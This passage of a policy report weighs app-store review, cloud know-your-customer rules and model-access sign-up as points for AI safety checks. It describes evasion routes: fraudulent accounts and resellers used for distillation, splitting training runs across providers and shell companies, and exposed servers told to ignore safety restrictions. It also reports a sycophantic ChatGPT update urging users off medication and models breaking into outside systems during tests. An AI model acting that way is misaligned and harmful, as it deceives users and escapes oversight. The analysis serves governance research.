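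Because this chatbot discusses medicines, Apple may examine it more closely. The app should remind users to check with a doctor. If it calculates drug doses, it must come from a hospital, drug manufacturer or similar body, or have a regulator's approval. Apple also asks makers of medical apps for a link to any regulatory clearance.

That link is already a short attached check, and Apple could ask for a link to an AI safety evaluation in the same way. In its guidelines, Apple does not currently ask developers which version of a model they use or whether anyone has tested it for safety.

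Google's app store has a separate policy, *AI-Generated Content*, for apps that generate images or video and apps in which talking to a chatbot is a central feature. These apps must prevent content that Google's other rules forbid, such as material that helps people exploit children, and must let users "report or flag offensive content to developers without needing to exit the app".

A reviewer can quickly see whether an app has a reporting button, but cannot tell from a short review how often the chatbot gives a wrong dose.

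### What an update triggers

When the firm submits a new version, it must describe every new feature and product change to Apple's reviewers in specific terms. For apps already in the store, Apple doesn't delay bug fixes for guideline violations unless they involve legal or safety problems. Apple also forbids apps from downloading code that changes their features after review.

This does little to control a model that runs on a server. The firm can switch to a cheaper model or rewrite the chatbot's instructions without sending Apple a new version of the app. The firm writes notes to reviewers only when it submits something, although the duty to describe product changes arguably covers these changes too.

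In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that ChatGPT had become excessively agreeable, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*). OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem, and an app store review done before the update could not have caught it.

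### A safety report attached to ordinary use

Google announced its reporting requirement in October 2023, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report* (2023). The requirement applies during ordinary conversations with the chatbot, when the app must let users report what it produced. Because users can do this every time they use the app, the check also covers changes to the model that no reviewer has seen.

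Its weakness is that the reports go to the developer, who has a commercial reason to keep the number of complaints quiet. Under Google's policy, developers "should" use the reports to improve their filters, but they don't have to count the reports, publish them or pass them to Google. The Android Developers Blog (2024) urged developers to monitor and prioritise feedback. It is hard for an outsider to verify whether developers do either.

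The button also covers only offensive content. A polite answer that gives the wrong dose is not offensive, and a user who follows it may never learn that it was wrong. And the button doesn't help people harmed by an app they don't use, such as a woman whose classmate uploads her photograph to an image generator.

Apple strengthened its rules on user-generated content in June 2026. ConductAtlas (2026) compared the old and new texts and reports that Apple can now demand that a developer remove forbidden content and submit a plan for doing better. If the response is poor, Apple may remove the app until the developer shows improvement. This sanction is stronger than any in Google's AI policy, but Apple can impose it only after it learns of the content.

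### What pooled reports can detect

Dai and colleagues propose what they call aggregated individual reporting, in which somebody collects reports about one AI system over time and looks for patterns. Anyone the system affects can report, including people who don't use it themselves. One of their examples closely resembles the hospital's note-taking assistant:

1. Doctors, nurses and patients report problems with the notes. Staff can attach the assistant's text and the corrections they made.
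2. The hospital pools the reports and looks for types of visit where errors keep recurring, such as visits about pregnancy complications.
3. If it finds a pattern, it tells the company that makes the assistant and gives staff temporary rules for using it in those cases.

The great advantage over a short test is the number of uses. The number of reports to expect is:

**expected reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that people report**

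Suppose the medicines chatbot answers a million questions a month and gives a dangerous dose in one answer out of 10,000. A 20-question test has about a 0.2% chance of revealing the fault. If users notice and report 5% of the failures, the developer receives about five reports a month. Those five are useful only if somebody recognises that they describe the same fault, which is unlikely if they arrive among thousands of complaints about rude answers.

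Pooling reports can also reveal that a system fails one group more than others. If pregnancy visits make up 4% of a hospital's visits, about 20 of every 500 reports should concern them. Sixty would be far more than chance would normally produce. But maternity staff might check notes more carefully than their colleagues, so the hospital would need to compare random samples of notes from pregnancy visits and other visits before concluding that the assistant is at fault.

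The United States has long pooled reports of side effects after vaccination. Doctors had noticed individual cases of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) linked to COVID-19 vaccines, and later analysis of the pooled reports showed that the higher risk appeared to be limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that comparing demographic groups from the start could have confirmed this sooner.

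By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned and requires a reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation prompted by the complaints as a whole, although academics have found troubling trends in them. Outsiders get even less from Google's button, because they cannot see the complaints and no public body requires a reply.

Who runs the system matters as well. A developer knows when it changed the model and can fix it, but can also ignore the reports. An outside group can't change the model and knows little beyond what the reports contain, though it can apply legal pressure or go to the press. An app store would also be an outsider but, unlike most outsiders, it could remove the app.

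Social media already pools some reports of problems with AI, but unevenly. Complaints about ChatGPT's flattery spread on Twitter partly because the examples were funny or shocking. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives in severe mental health crises that ChatGPT appeared to have caused, but OpenAI announced no response comparable to the one it gave the flattery complaints. Dai and colleagues suspect that Reddit's individual stories made the scale of the problem harder to see, but note that it was also harder to fix than a bad update. In June 2025 they knew of no public system for pooling such reports about AI in mainstream use.

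### Apps that undress people

The best recent evidence of what store review misses comes from tests of "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude or sexualised image. Both companies' rules forbid this. In January 2026, testers searched the two stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tried dozens of the apps they found, plus others from a list CNBC had shared. They used only the apps' free features and AI-generated pictures of fictional women.

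Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* reports that 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's could undress a woman in a picture or put her in a bikini or similar clothing. There were 64 different apps, 38 of them in both stores, with 705 million downloads in total. Many were general image editors or face-swapping tools, so most of the downloads may have had nothing to do with nudity.

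Some of the apps would have been hard to catch in a short review. DreamFace turns photographs into talking avatars and dance videos, and its terms prohibit sexual content. A reviewer who requested a talking avatar would have seen nothing wrong, but the app produced a topless video when a tester requested one. The iPhone version of WonderSnap blocked a request to remove a woman's top but showed her dancing in a bikini. The Android version did both, so testing one version would not have shown what the other allowed.

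Other apps should have been easy to catch. Bodiva, in Apple's store, offered a ready-made template called "Show Off Body" that undressed the test figure at a tap. WonderSnap's menu included "tear clothes". A reviewer could have found these by trying the features on the screen, without thinking of a clever prompt.

The stores acted quickly once the testers gave them their list. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 apps, although Tech Transparency Project counted 27. Google removed 31. That left about 20 apps in Apple's store and 24 in Google's at the time of the count. Apple had warned other developers that they risked removal, and at least one had already tightened its filters.

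Campaign for Accountability, the testers' parent organisation, announced in an April press release, *TTP Report* (2026), that the stores were still approving some nudify apps and that their search and advertising systems sometimes led users to them. Nearly 40% of the top results for terms such as "nudify" and "deepnude" could create such images, according to Tech Newsday's *Apple, Google search tools flagged for surfacing “nudify” deepfake apps* (2026). The first result for "deepfake" in Apple's store was a paid advertisement for a face-swapping app. Google's policy leaves much of the search for violations to outsiders. The company replied that it investigates them when they are reported and takes "appropriate action", according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

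The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The European Union went further. In December 2026, the European Commission announced that nudification apps themselves were banned from 2 December. It is too soon to tell whether store review has improved since then.

### Labels that developers write themselves

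Apple and Google both base an app's age rating on information from its developer. The nudify investigation is a rough test of that system, because several of the apps had different ratings in the two stores.

| App | Rating in Google's store | Rating in Apple's store |
|---|---|---|
| DreamFace | 13 and over | 9 and over |
| Collart | All ages | 12 and over |
| Swapify | Everyone | 12 and over |
| RemakeFace | All ages | 17 and over |

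The stores' different rating scales may explain some of the gaps, but not why any store rated an app that produces nude images as suitable for a nine-year-old. Apple had rated some of the apps as suitable for four-year-olds, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*.

These cases show that a false label can pass both companies' reviews, even though Apple tells developers to answer the age-rating questions honestly. They don't show how often age ratings are wrong, because the testers went looking for apps that broke the rules. Estimating that would require testing a random sample of apps.

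The developers may not all have lied, either. Google's store rated AI Dress Up, an app for trying on clothes, suitable for all ages, and its maker said it had never intended the app to undress anyone. A developer answering questions about what an app is for can easily overlook what its model will do when someone asks. In a safety declaration, developers should therefore report what they tried to make the app do in tests and what happened, rather than state whether the app is safe.

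### Plug-ins inside the chatbot

A chatbot can also offer plug-ins made by other firms, which let it do things like book a flight or search a database. Apple leaves most of the checking to the chatbot's developer. The developer must publish an index of the plug-ins it offers, take responsibility for whether they follow Apple's guidelines, and get the user's consent each time the app shares data with one.

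The index is useful because it gives inspectors a complete list to sample from, which New York City's hiring law never provided. But a plug-in that runs on another firm's server can change after it is listed, just as the chatbot's model can. A developer that offers hundreds of plug-ins also faces the store's problem of finding a few bad products among many, usually with far fewer reviewers.

### Can a law give stores this job?

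Several US states already require app stores to check their users' ages. The first of these laws to take effect, in Texas, requires stores to verify every user's age and to obtain a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. Developers must state which of four age groups their app suits. The store then sends them the user's age group and consent status in an "age signal", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* explains.

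The courts have not decided whether the law is constitutional. The table draws on Cobler and Nguyen (2026), *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, and, for the last step, Sellers (2026), *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A federal judge blocks the law days before it is due to start, finding that it probably violates the right to free speech |
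| May 2026 | The federal appeals court for the region lets Texas enforce the law until it rules |
| July 2026 | The Supreme Court declines to intervene and gives no reasons |
| August 2026 | The appeals court hears arguments, including over the legal definition of an app store |

The judge who blocked the law compared it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door. This objection would apply less directly to an AI safety report, because the report would burden the company that makes the product, and an adult could still download the app without handing over personal data. Developers might object instead that the state was forcing them to speak, so a legislature would be safer asking for facts, such as a model's version and test results, than for opinions about its risks.

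Critics of the Texas law also argue that its definition of the host covers Amazon whenever someone buys a book on a Kindle and Microsoft whenever someone buys a game on an Xbox, according to Bloomberg Government's *Developers Worry About Compliance With Texas App Store Law* (2025). The same report describes app stores and social media companies each trying to make the other responsible for checking ages, with small developers caught between them. A law on AI checks would probably start a similar argument among stores, app makers and model developers.

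Other states have kept legislating despite the lawsuits. By June 2026 Utah and Louisiana had amended their laws, and Alabama had adopted one that starts on 1 January 2027, according to *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026). Alabama's law addresses a weakness that also slowed Motor Voter. The earlier acts cover only people who open an account after the law starts, but Alabama gives stores until October 2027 to check older accounts too, JD Supra's *Alabama Becomes the Fourth State to Enact An App Store Accountability Act* reports. Alabama's law also covers preinstalled apps. An AI law should cover these apps too, since a phone maker's own assistant may never go through store review.

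### The stores' power and their commission

Apple and Google have more power over developers than New York's garages had over drivers, because the maker of the medicines chatbot can hardly do without their stores. Apple can also expel a developer who deceives its reviewers, which would remove all the firm's apps from its store.

The stores seem more hesitant to act against big companies. In January 2026, users of the social network X were using its Grok chatbot to undress women and children in photographs. Three US senators and several advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) mentions that Apple threatened to remove apps like Grok, but both apps were still in the two stores at the end of January. X promised to restrict the feature, but regulators in Britain, the European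 Union and California had also opened investigations, so the promise cannot be credited to the stores alone.

The stores also take up to 30% of purchases made inside the apps they review. The 64 nudify apps had brought in $117 million over their lifetimes, so the two companies' share was at most about $35 million. That is very little for companies of this size, so neglect probably explains why the apps stayed up better than greed does. But neither company loses much by leaving a bad app in place, which is one of Kraakman's conditions for making a gatekeeper legally responsible.

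A more serious conflict is that Apple and Google make their own AI assistants. If a law let them decide which rival chatbots were safe enough to list, they could delay a competitor and cite safety as the reason. Apple already reserves the right to reject anything it believes is "over the line". A public body should therefore write the test and hear appeals, and the stores should only collect the results.

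Competition between stores would reduce this power but could also weaken the checks. In the European Union and Japan, developers can offer iPhone apps through other marketplaces after a more limited review that Apple calls notarization. In Apple's February 2026 guidelines, the ban on pornographic material does not apply to this review. If a safety check applied only to Apple's own store, an app that failed it could move to another marketplace. To prevent this, the law would have to cover every marketplace above a certain size, and even then people could open many of the same chatbots in a web browser.

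Stores are best suited to collecting information and removing apps. A law could make each developer name its model, link to an evaluation and report any change of model, including one made on a server. Developers could also send an outside body monthly totals of user reports and the text of those about serious harm. That body could then choose apps to test and download them as an ordinary customer would. The nudify investigation found dozens of apps that both companies' reviewers had let through, using little more than the stores' search boxes, a list from CNBC and some artificial photographs.

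## Can cloud and model-access sign-up carry AI safety checks?

A chatbot that people open in a web browser never goes through app review, but its maker still needs a language model. The maker can rent computing power from a cloud company and run a model there, or buy access to a model that another company runs. Both require opening an account, so either company could ask for a safety check at sign-up.

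The two hosts would see very different things. Suppose the maker of the hospital's note-taking assistant opened an account of each kind.

| | Cloud company renting out chips | Company selling access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| At sign-up | Name, email address, payment details | The same, and sometimes the intended use |
| Afterwards | Number and type of chips, hours used, network traffic | The app maker's instructions, the text of each consultation, each draft note |
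| Usually hidden | The model, the instructions and the patient data | The doctor's corrections and what happened to the patient |

A model seller does not always review the customer text it could see, because some contracts limit how long it may keep that text and its staff could not read millions of consultations. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell both cloud computing and model access, so they could attach a check to either kind of account.

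### The American proposal of 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Its first concern was hackers, who could rent American servers, attack a target and move to new servers before investigators traced them. It also worried that foreign customers could rent enough computing power to train AI models that help with cyberattacks. The reasoning is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), and the text of the rule is in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). It would have worked as follows:

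1. The cloud company writes a customer identification programme suited to its size and risks.
2. Before opening an account, it finds out whether the customer and its owners are American. An owner here means anyone who holds at least 25% of the customer or exercises substantial control over it.
3. From foreign customers and owners it collects names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and the internet addresses they connect from.
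4. It verifies their identity, from documents or in another way. The programme must set out when the company will refuse, restrict or close an account it cannot verify.
5. It keeps the records for two years after the account closes or was last used.
6. It makes its foreign resellers do the same. If a reseller does not fix a known failure, the company must end the relationship within 30 days.
7. Within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer is training a large AI model of the kind the Department worries about, it reports the training run to the Department.

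The Department defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, which the Department could infer if a company deliberately avoided the facts. This definition is stricter than GSA's contract clause, under which a seller can avoid reporting by not looking. The reporting duty could also begin partway through a project, if a customer started with a small model and then enlarged it past the limit.

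The report would have included the customer's name, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected the finished model from theft. It would not have included any evaluation of the model's behaviour. The government would have learned who was training a large model, but would have had to ask about safety separately.

The proposal almost entirely excluded American customers. Once a cloud company had established that a customer and all its owners were American, none of the other duties applied to that account. A company in Ohio could have deployed a dangerous chatbot about medicines after supplying only proof that it was American.

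The proposal also covered only cloud services on which customers can run software they choose. Customers who buy access to a finished model usually cannot do that, so most model sellers would probably have had no duties under it either.

### What happened to the proposal

The Department does not appear to have finished the rule by the end of 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies *voluntarily* report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). There would be less need for such a bill if reporting were already compulsory.

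The proposal rested on two executive orders. The first, which President Trump signed in January 2021, called for customer identification. The second, which President Biden signed in October 2023, added the reports on training runs and the identity checks by foreign resellers. Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* refers to it as repealed. The 2021 order seems to have survived, so the Department could probably still finish the part on customer identification, but it no longer has an instruction to collect reports on AI training.

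### A licence for the chips instead

In November 2026 the government took a different approach to some of the same customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

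The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Motor Voter set no such deadline for existing drivers. The rule also covers later changes. A data centre that buys chips for European customers and then rents them to a Chinese company above the limit needs a licence at that point, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

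The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion (10^15) operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so about 750 such chips reach the limit. At 40% of full speed, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in the American state laws. The rule applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

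Earlier policy depended more on what the customer intended to do. According to Kharon, the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that cloud services used to train models for Chinese companies might need a licence if the supplier knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A cloud company can rarely learn about a customer's military connections from a sign-up form. The new rule is probably easier to apply, because the company can more easily find out where the customer's parent company is headquartered and how many chips the customer rents.

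One exemption still depends on use. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, need no licence. A customer could claim to be running one while using its chips to train a language model, and the data centre would need some way to tell the difference.

The new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy, and it requires no safety test. But it shows that a government can make identity checks a condition of large-scale cloud service, even outside its own territory, when it controls the supply of the hardware.

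### Why use cloud companies at all?

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrowed the idea from banks, which must identify their clients. They argued that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that checking the largest customers could let a government learn of new models before release. A cloud company can also limit a customer's use or cut off access at any time, which is impossible once a chip has been sold and shipped.

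In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) described four roles that cloud companies could play: protecting models and data centres from theft, keeping records for governments, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by withdrawing service. They argued that the companies already hold most of the information needed to estimate how much computation a customer has used and to judge whether the customer is training or running a model.

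Record keeping is the easiest of these roles to defend, because it requires little information beyond what a company needs for billing. Enforcement is harder to defend, because a cloud company that wrongly cuts off the hospital's assistant could disrupt patient care. The company also depends on its customers for income and may compete with some of them.

### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

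The Department received 21 comments when it first asked for views in 2021. Some commenters wanted any scheme to respect European and Californian privacy law, while others hoped it would give investigators data that European privacy law had made harder to obtain. The Department decided not to require national identity numbers because it considered this burdensome and unnecessary, and it proposed limits on who could see the records. The companies would still have held names, payment details and connection records for every foreign customer, including dissidents and journalists with good reason to stay anonymous.

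The Department estimated that the rule would cost between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range was wide mainly because the Department did not know how many firms the rule would cover. It counted 25 main cloud companies for the low estimate. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country, though it did not expect most of them to be affected.

Even the high estimate may be too low for the biggest companies, because it assumed that each firm would open only 1,000 covered accounts a year. The Department estimated that each account would take 20 minutes of staff time, which would cost about $39. At that rate, a company that opened a million accounts a year for foreign customers would spend $39 million, although it would surely automate much of the work.

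A threshold based on computing power would avoid most of this burden. The 2024 proposal had to cover small accounts because a hacker needs only one cheap server, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months. Egan and Heim therefore wanted a threshold that would exempt ordinary customers. If AI were the only concern, the cloud company could carefully identify a few large customers and let everyone else sign up with an email address and a card.

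The Department rejected an exemption for small cloud companies, reasoning that attackers would use them. Customers could avoid AI safety checks in the same way if small hosts were exempt. A threshold based on the customer's use would be harder to avoid than one based on the host's size.

Some commenters warned that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud companies if the government gained its proposed power to ban or restrict accounts for particular people or countries. Identity checks could push some customers away too. The 2024 proposal did not treat the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as American providers, so a customer might have been able to avoid the rules by moving to a foreign subsidiary of the same company.

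The 2026 rule makes moving abroad harder because it applies to the chips "wherever located". It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The US government may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

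The case of Megaspeed shows why the US government looked at more than the data centre's address. The Singapore company sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The investigation is still open, but whatever its result, a customer with a Singapore address can be working for someone elsewhere.

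### Spotting a large training run from the bill

A cloud company can estimate the size of a training run without seeing the model or its data:

**operations = number of chips × top speed per chip × share of top speed used × seconds**

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, and uses 40% of that speed on average:

1. Together the chips perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second.
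2. Reaching 10^26 operations takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 25 million seconds.
3. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the run takes about 290 days.
4. The bill for that period shows about 69 million chip-hours, meaning one chip rented for one hour, 69 million times.

The company knows the number of chips and the hours but may have to guess what share of their top speed the chips reached. If the true share were 20%, the same bill would represent only half of 10^26 operations. The company can still set a firm lower limit on the chip-hours needed. Even at full speed, these chips need about 28 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations, so a customer billed for fewer cannot have completed such a run there. Faster chips would lower that figure, and so would training with less precise numbers, which many chips can process more quickly.

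A contract for 10,000 chips for a year would give the company enough reason to ask questions without waiting 290 days. The 2024 proposal would have made a transaction reportable if it *could* result in a covered model.

### Dividing the work between providers

A customer that wanted to hide the run could divide it. The table assumes the same chips and the same 40% use.

| Number of providers | Chip-hours on each bill | Operations at 40% use | Operations if the chips ran at full speed |
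|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 million | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 17 million | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 7 million | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

If a customer split a 10^26 run among four providers, each could correctly conclude that no run of that size had taken place on its machines. The customer could rent 2,500 chips from each provider at the same time, although the chips would have to exchange updates over long distances, which can slow training. It would be simpler to rent 10,000 chips from one provider for 72 days, then copy the partly trained model to the next provider and continue there. None of the four would have much reason to suspect that the others were involved.

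A lower reporting threshold would help. If providers reported every customer above 10^25 operations, all four providers would file a report, but so would many others whose customers were running smaller, harmless projects. The government would also have to add the four reports together, which it could do only if it could trace the four accounts to the same owner. A customer could prevent this by using four shell companies, unless the identity checks found who controlled them. Counting computation and checking ownership are therefore much more useful together.

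The 2026 rule partly addresses this problem by counting linked data centres as one. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose networks let them share resources and balance work as a single system. The rule should catch a company that spreads one customer's work over its own connected sites, but it would probably miss a customer that moves a partly trained model from one independent provider to another.

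### Why the bill shows so little about safety

Most firms that rent chips for AI products use them to run a model that has already been trained. If the hospital's assistant runs on eight rented chips, the cloud company bills for eight chips whether the assistant's notes are correct or leave out a drug dose. The app maker might be able to fix the fault with one sentence in its instructions to the model, which wouldn't change the bill.

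A popular and harmless product can also use more computing power than a dangerous one. Ten thousand chips answering homework questions for 290 days use the same 69 million chip-hours as the training run above. The cloud company could often tell the two apart, because training usually keeps all the chips steadily busy, while demand for answers rises and falls with the time of day. But even if the company could always tell them apart, it would not know whether the answers were safe.

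Inspecting customers' machines would reveal more, but it would expose patient records and trade secrets, and many customers choose a cloud company because it promises not to look. Hardware attestation could confirm which model is running without exposing the data, but not how well the product works. Cloud companies are therefore a reasonable place to look for the makers of very large models, but they are poorly placed to check most deployed systems.

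### Checks that model sellers already make

Companies that sell access to AI models have attached checks to their accounts without waiting for a law. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves before using some of its advanced models. A person shows a government identity document, which can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Amazon asks first-time users of Anthropic's models on its Bedrock service to submit a form describing their intended use.

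Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places it does not serve, such as China. The 2024 American proposal would have covered smaller stakes. If a Chinese investor held 30% of a Singapore company, the proposal would have required a cloud company to identify that investor, but Anthropic's 50% test alone would not bar the Singapore company.

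The strictest checks concern hacking. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who verify their identity use its models for defensive work that its safeguards might otherwise interrupt. In April Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Choosing customers individually allows a much more careful check than a web form, but would not work for the many thousands of firms that build ordinary products.

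All these checks protect the model or the public from bad customers. A safety check on a deployed system has a different aim, because an honest, fully identified firm can still build a medicines chatbot that gives the wrong dose. An identity check would at least tell investigators whom to contact afterwards. The use-case form is closer to a safety check, and a model seller could easily extend it into a safety declaration.

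### Distillation and the hidden customer

A sign-up check can fail to identify the real customer. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The alleged purpose was *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

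Anthropic's figures give an average of about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could reach that in a few weeks, so many of the accounts would have looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic does not sell its models in China, but it reported that the developers had gained access through resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

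Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

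The accusations warrant caution because Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, the US government treats China as a rival, and outsiders cannot examine the account records. A model seller sees the questions and answers but not what the customer does with them later, so it has to infer distillation from patterns such as many accounts asking similar questions. How much the Chinese models gained matters little for sign-up checks. If Anthropic's claims are even roughly right, thousands of accounts got past its checks, and it found them by watching how they behaved afterwards.

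Stricter identification would have made this more expensive, because a network that needed a different person's identity document for each of 24,000 accounts would have had to buy, borrow or forge them. But a reseller could instead open one genuine business account, pass every check and send its customers' requests through it. The 2024 proposal would have required resellers to identify their own customers, but only when they resold computing power. A similar duty for resellers of model access would be more useful here than a longer sign-up form.

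Most makers of ordinary AI products have no reason to hide behind a reseller, so a safety check at sign-up could still reach them. That might change if the check became slow or hard to pass. Some firms would then buy access from a reseller that didn't check its customers, and the model seller would have a safety report on the reseller instead of on the product.

### Asking when the product is ready

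Sign-up is also a difficult time for a safety check because the product often doesn't exist yet. The firm making the hospital's assistant opens an account to build it. The firm can describe its plans then, but it has no finished instructions, no connection to patient records and nothing to test.

A model seller could ask its safety questions after sign-up, when a firm requests a higher usage limit to serve paying customers. By then the firm should have a working product. Firms with existing accounts would face the check too, because they would request higher limits as their products grew. A product that never needed a higher limit would miss the check, so the seller would also have to ask about risky uses, such as medical advice, whatever the product's size.

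The model seller could detect some changes itself, because an app maker normally sends its instructions to the model with every request. When those instructions change, the seller's software could prompt the firm to update its declaration. With the firm's permission, an independent tester could run invented consultations through the same instructions and count the missing doses. The tester would also need access to the finished product, because this test would miss any software the seller never sees, such as a program that shortens the note before the doctor reads it.

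## Which AI systems pass through none of these points?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a home computer sells nothing to a government, submits nothing to an app store and needs no cloud account. Safety checks at those three points would miss that system. Many other systems would pass through only one of them.

The table assumes that every government buyer, app store, cloud company and model seller in the United States checked every AI product it handled. That goes well beyond what any of them does now, including GSA under its clause on language models.

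| Who builds, runs or buys the system | Government purchasing | App stores | Cloud or model-access sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm selling a phone app built on a rented model | Partly, if a government buys it | Reached | Reached |
| Person running an open-weight model at home | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| AI company using an unreleased model internally | Missed | Missed | Partly, if it rents its chips |
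| Service that people open in a browser | Partly, if a government buys it | Missed | Partly, if its maker rents chips or a model |
| Private buyer, such as a private hospital | Missed | Partly, if the product is also an app | Partly, through the supplier's account |
| Foreign host and its customers | Partly, if a government buys the product | Partly, if the product is an app | Missed, unless the host's own country requires a check |
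| Agents that call other agents | Partly: the product bought, not the agents it calls | Partly: the app, not the agents behind it | Partly: each account, not the combination |

### Models on private machines

Nobody knows how many people run models on their own machines, but downloads have grown quickly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Total downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. About three-quarters were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, many of which can run on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card.

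Downloads are a poor measure of use. Software that fetches the same model every night for a routine test adds a download each time, while a company that downloads a model once and offers it to 10,000 employees adds only one. Usage figures from hosting companies don't solve this problem because, as *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out, they leave out local use.

Survey estimates of how many developers use only open models vary widely. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a global survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Half used both open and closed models, and 29% used only open ones. In Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), 45% of more than 1,000 engineers used open-weight models, but over 90% of those also used closed ones, so fewer than 5% of all respondents used open-weight models alone.

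The two surveys probably reached different people. Amplify is an investor and describes its respondents as unusually experienced with AI, while SlashData's sample included East Asia, where open models are more popular. Neither figure measures self-hosting directly, because a developer can also rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which requires sign-up. Only 23% of Amplify's respondents had built their own system for running models. The share of developers who never open an account with any host is therefore probably well below 29%.

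Some self-hosted models can be detected because their owners have left them open to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that 293 days of scanning found 175,108 computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a free program for using models locally. More than a third of the computers appeared only once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings, so the number in steady use is much smaller than the total.

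About 48% of these computers offered models that could call tools, which may let the models run code or use other software. At least 201 had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety restrictions. The researchers could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the computers, depending on the method, so an inspector would often have trouble finding the owner.

However, 32% of the computers belonged to the largest cloud companies, so whoever rented them must have opened an account. Requiring a safety check at sign-up could reach these users even though they run the model themselves. Another 32% were on telecom and home networks, where no hosting company could carry out the check.

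The scan also missed computers that don't accept connections from the internet. SentinelLABS found that Ollama is private by default, but *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) describes it as public by default. If SentinelLABS is right, the scan probably missed most Ollama users. Either way, the count does not include models running on other programs.

### Unreleased models inside AI companies

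An AI company can use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability.

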